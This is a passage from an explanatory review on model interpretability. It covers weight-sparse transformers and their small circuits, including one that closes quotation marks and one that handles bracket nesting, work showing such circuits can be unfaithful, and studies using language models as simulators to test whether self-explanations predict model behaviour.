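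The bail records suggest that a simple model could help in a different situation, where a few features predict nearly as well as many and people treat similar cases differently. This benefit is only a prediction until judges try the rule. When models gave people advice, explaining the predictions seldom made final decisions more accurate. The clearest exception was detecting fake reviews, where people on their own could do little better than guess. A more direct test would randomly assign judges or doctors to learn a short rule, receive the same rule's output as advice, or receive advice from a more accurate black box, and then compare their decisions.

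## Sparsity and simulation in language models

Friedler and colleagues' participants could run a small neural network by hand because the worksheet needed only eighteen multiplications. A language model, which predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of one), may have billions of weights. With one billion, a person doing one multiplication a second without a break would need about 32 years to predict a single token. A language model also has no short list of named features, such as number of bathrooms and floor area. Its input is the preceding text, and most of its neurons, the units that hold its intermediate results, respond to many unrelated things.

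Researchers try to shrink the part of a language model that a person has to read. They can make the weights sparse by setting most of them to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They can also make the activity sparse, so that only a few neurons are active for any one token, although those neurons may still have thousands of connections.

### Training a model with few weights

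Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, took the first approach at OpenAI. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights (in absolute value) to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the share to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as giving each neuron a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

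What remains is still far too much to read, so the researchers looked for circuits. A circuit is a small part of the model that can do one task without the rest. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, software learned which internal parts to keep by minimizing

error on the task + k × number of parts kept

This has the same form as the penalty on the size of a rule set, with k as the amount added for each part. The software froze every part outside the circuit at its average value. The researchers accepted a circuit once its error (cross-entropy loss) fell to 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% (e^−0.15) for the right continuation.

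At any given level of error, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task, which suggests that the circuit was necessary.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains hard.

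### A circuit that closes quotation marks

In Python, quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it began with. One sparse model picks the matching closing mark using 12 parts and 9 connections.

An early layer has two relevant neurons. One, the detector, is positive on any opening quotation mark. The other is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. Later in the network, an attention head takes a weighted average over the earlier tokens. It gives most of the weight to tokens where the detector is high, and what it averages is the output of the second neuron. Here are invented values for a model that has read *print("good morning* and has to close the quotation:

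| Token | Detector | Type of mark | Share of attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| (" | 1 | +1 | 0.94 | +0.94 |
| good | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| morning | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **1.00** | **+0.94** |

A positive total makes a double mark more likely. If the text had opened with a single mark, the total would have been −0.94.

A person can follow this circuit as easily as a short formula, but it covers only one task, closing quotation marks. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Only some of these components keep the same meaning across ordinary code.

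### Predicting the model from a circuit

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit should treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues used this reasoning to find inputs that would make the full model fail. It closed long nested lists with too few brackets, and an extra open bracket in an earlier comment made it close a flat list with too many. Such inputs could also make dense models of similar ability fail.

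This comes close to counterfactual simulation and is better evidence of understanding than the size of a circuit. But the researchers made the predictions themselves, after spending about a day on each of three circuits chosen because they looked simple. Nobody tried to predict the same failures without the circuit, so there is no way to tell how much it helped. The main results measure the number of connections, which the researchers call "only a proxy" for interpretability. The researchers did not test whether other people could use the circuits to predict the model's behavior.

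### Small circuits that give the wrong reason

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple English stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, though the advantage was weaker on one of three tasks. Drori then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model should continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit with about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 parts for the corresponding real task of choosing "he" or "she". A small circuit that works can therefore be partly a product of the search.

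Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". A model can get this right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Both methods work if one name is male and the other female, as they always were in the sentences used for the search. If both names are female, the second method always fails. The full model was right about 81% of the time when the names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used something like the first method. Yet the search often produced a circuit that used only the second. Like the surrogate that relied on pensions instead of an age limit, such a circuit gives the right outputs on the search sentences but uses a different method from the full model.

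Drori set the unused parts to zero instead of freezing them at their averages. This made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful, so the results are weaker evidence against the original circuits. The results also concern the search for circuits and don't show whether sparse training itself helps. The bracket circuit is better supported because it predicted mistakes that the full model made.

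### Other ways to make the parts readable

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether the role of a single weight can be described. They switched off one weight at a time, and a language model wrote a short rule for where this changed the predictions, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On new text, rules reliably passed for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. The fairest comparison is 9.6% with 1.5%, because those two models share an architecture and training data. Even in the better sparse model, most of the remaining weights had no rule that passed, though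 the rules could describe only simple patterns in nearby tokens.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) made the activity sparse instead. Its model, trained on children's stories, uses only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block for any one token. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, described what activated a neuron, then used that description to predict whether each new passage would activate it. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing.

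Others start from existing models, which avoids training an expensive sparse one. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a dense table of weights with the product of two sparse tables that behaves almost identically. They tested this on models with up to 27 billion weights, though in the largest they replaced only one table. They judged success by how closely the replacement matched the original and how few connections its circuits needed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that the neurons of ordinary language models already give descriptions as sparse as those from a popular method for untangling neurons, so special training may not always be necessary.

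The work on single weights and on sparse activity both used a language model in place of a human reader. Researchers do the same when they test explanations that language models write about their own answers.

### Language models as simulators

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual simulation to these explanations. A good explanation of one answer should let people infer how the model would answer many other questions (generality), and those inferences should be right (precision).

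How well people can predict a language model's answers from its explanations depends on which questions are chosen. Suppose a model's output is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. A person can't tell from this explanation whether the model would also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because it doesn't include the weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

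Testing people on thousands of questions is expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the simulator. It predicts the answers once without the explanation and once with it, and the researchers compare the two accuracies. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

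The study covered 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two facts. Averaged over five simulators, explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. Normalized gain is the increase in accuracy divided by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers.

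On different tasks, however, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that the original models' explanations did not improve predictions across five simulators. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, the explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

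A simulator can also score well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested this with text classifiers that identified, for example, the occupation of the person in a biography or the emotion in a comment. Four language models served as simulators and predicted the classifiers' outputs on new texts. They first saw only a description of the task, or also examples of the classifier's predictions, or explanations as well. The explanations listed concepts the classifier used, marked influential words or gave reasons in plain English.

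The classifier had got half of the test texts wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct class would score 50%. But simulators given only the task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets. A simulator that was right whenever the classifier was right would also have to repeat 40% of the classifier's mistakes to reach 70% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Presumably some texts mislead both systems in the same way. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily come from the explanation, even when right and wrong cases are balanced, as Hase and Bansal did.

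Explanations usually raised the scores, but only slightly. In a comparison using biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words like "dentistry" and "teeth", while another used "scholarship" and "professor". Both sets of explanations led to the same average score, 71.2%. Telling the simulators to imitate the classifier generally made them less accurate. Explanations helped most when classes such as anger and annoyance were hard to tell apart and the simulators could rely less on what they already knew.

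Renaming the classes "Class 1" and "Class 2" prevents the simulator from answering from the names, but an explanation can then score well by revealing which name belongs to which number. Poché and colleagues built a dummy explanation that did only this, and it beat every real list of concepts, although it contained no information about how the classifier works.

They call the shortcut a hypothesis, since small gains could also mean the explanations were uninformative. One of the four simulators did not show the same small gains. All four were fairly small models, with at most 15 billion weights, and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might use explanations better.

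### Claims made without human participants

A high simulation score is weak evidence for an explanation unless the researchers also report the score without the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* meets this standard because it compares the two accuracies, and any knowledge the simulators already had would raise both. If researchers hide the class names, they also need a dummy explanation like the one above to check that the gain doesn't come from leaked labels.

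Even when an explanation does improve predictions, the gain depends on who or what is predicting. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports that explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, largely because the stronger one predicted better without them. A person who knows less than either model might gain more from the same explanation, or might not understand it. Singh and colleagues' results for regressions and trees suggest that language models can also find different formats easy.

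People can take shortcuts too, so experiments with people need the same comparison. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* made the comparison with both language models and people, giving the people 50 of the questions with seven follow-ups each. Explanations improved both groups' predictions, which supports using a simulator to test whether this kind of explanation helps at all. To use a simulator to choose between explanations, researchers would also have to show that it ranks them in the same order as people do.
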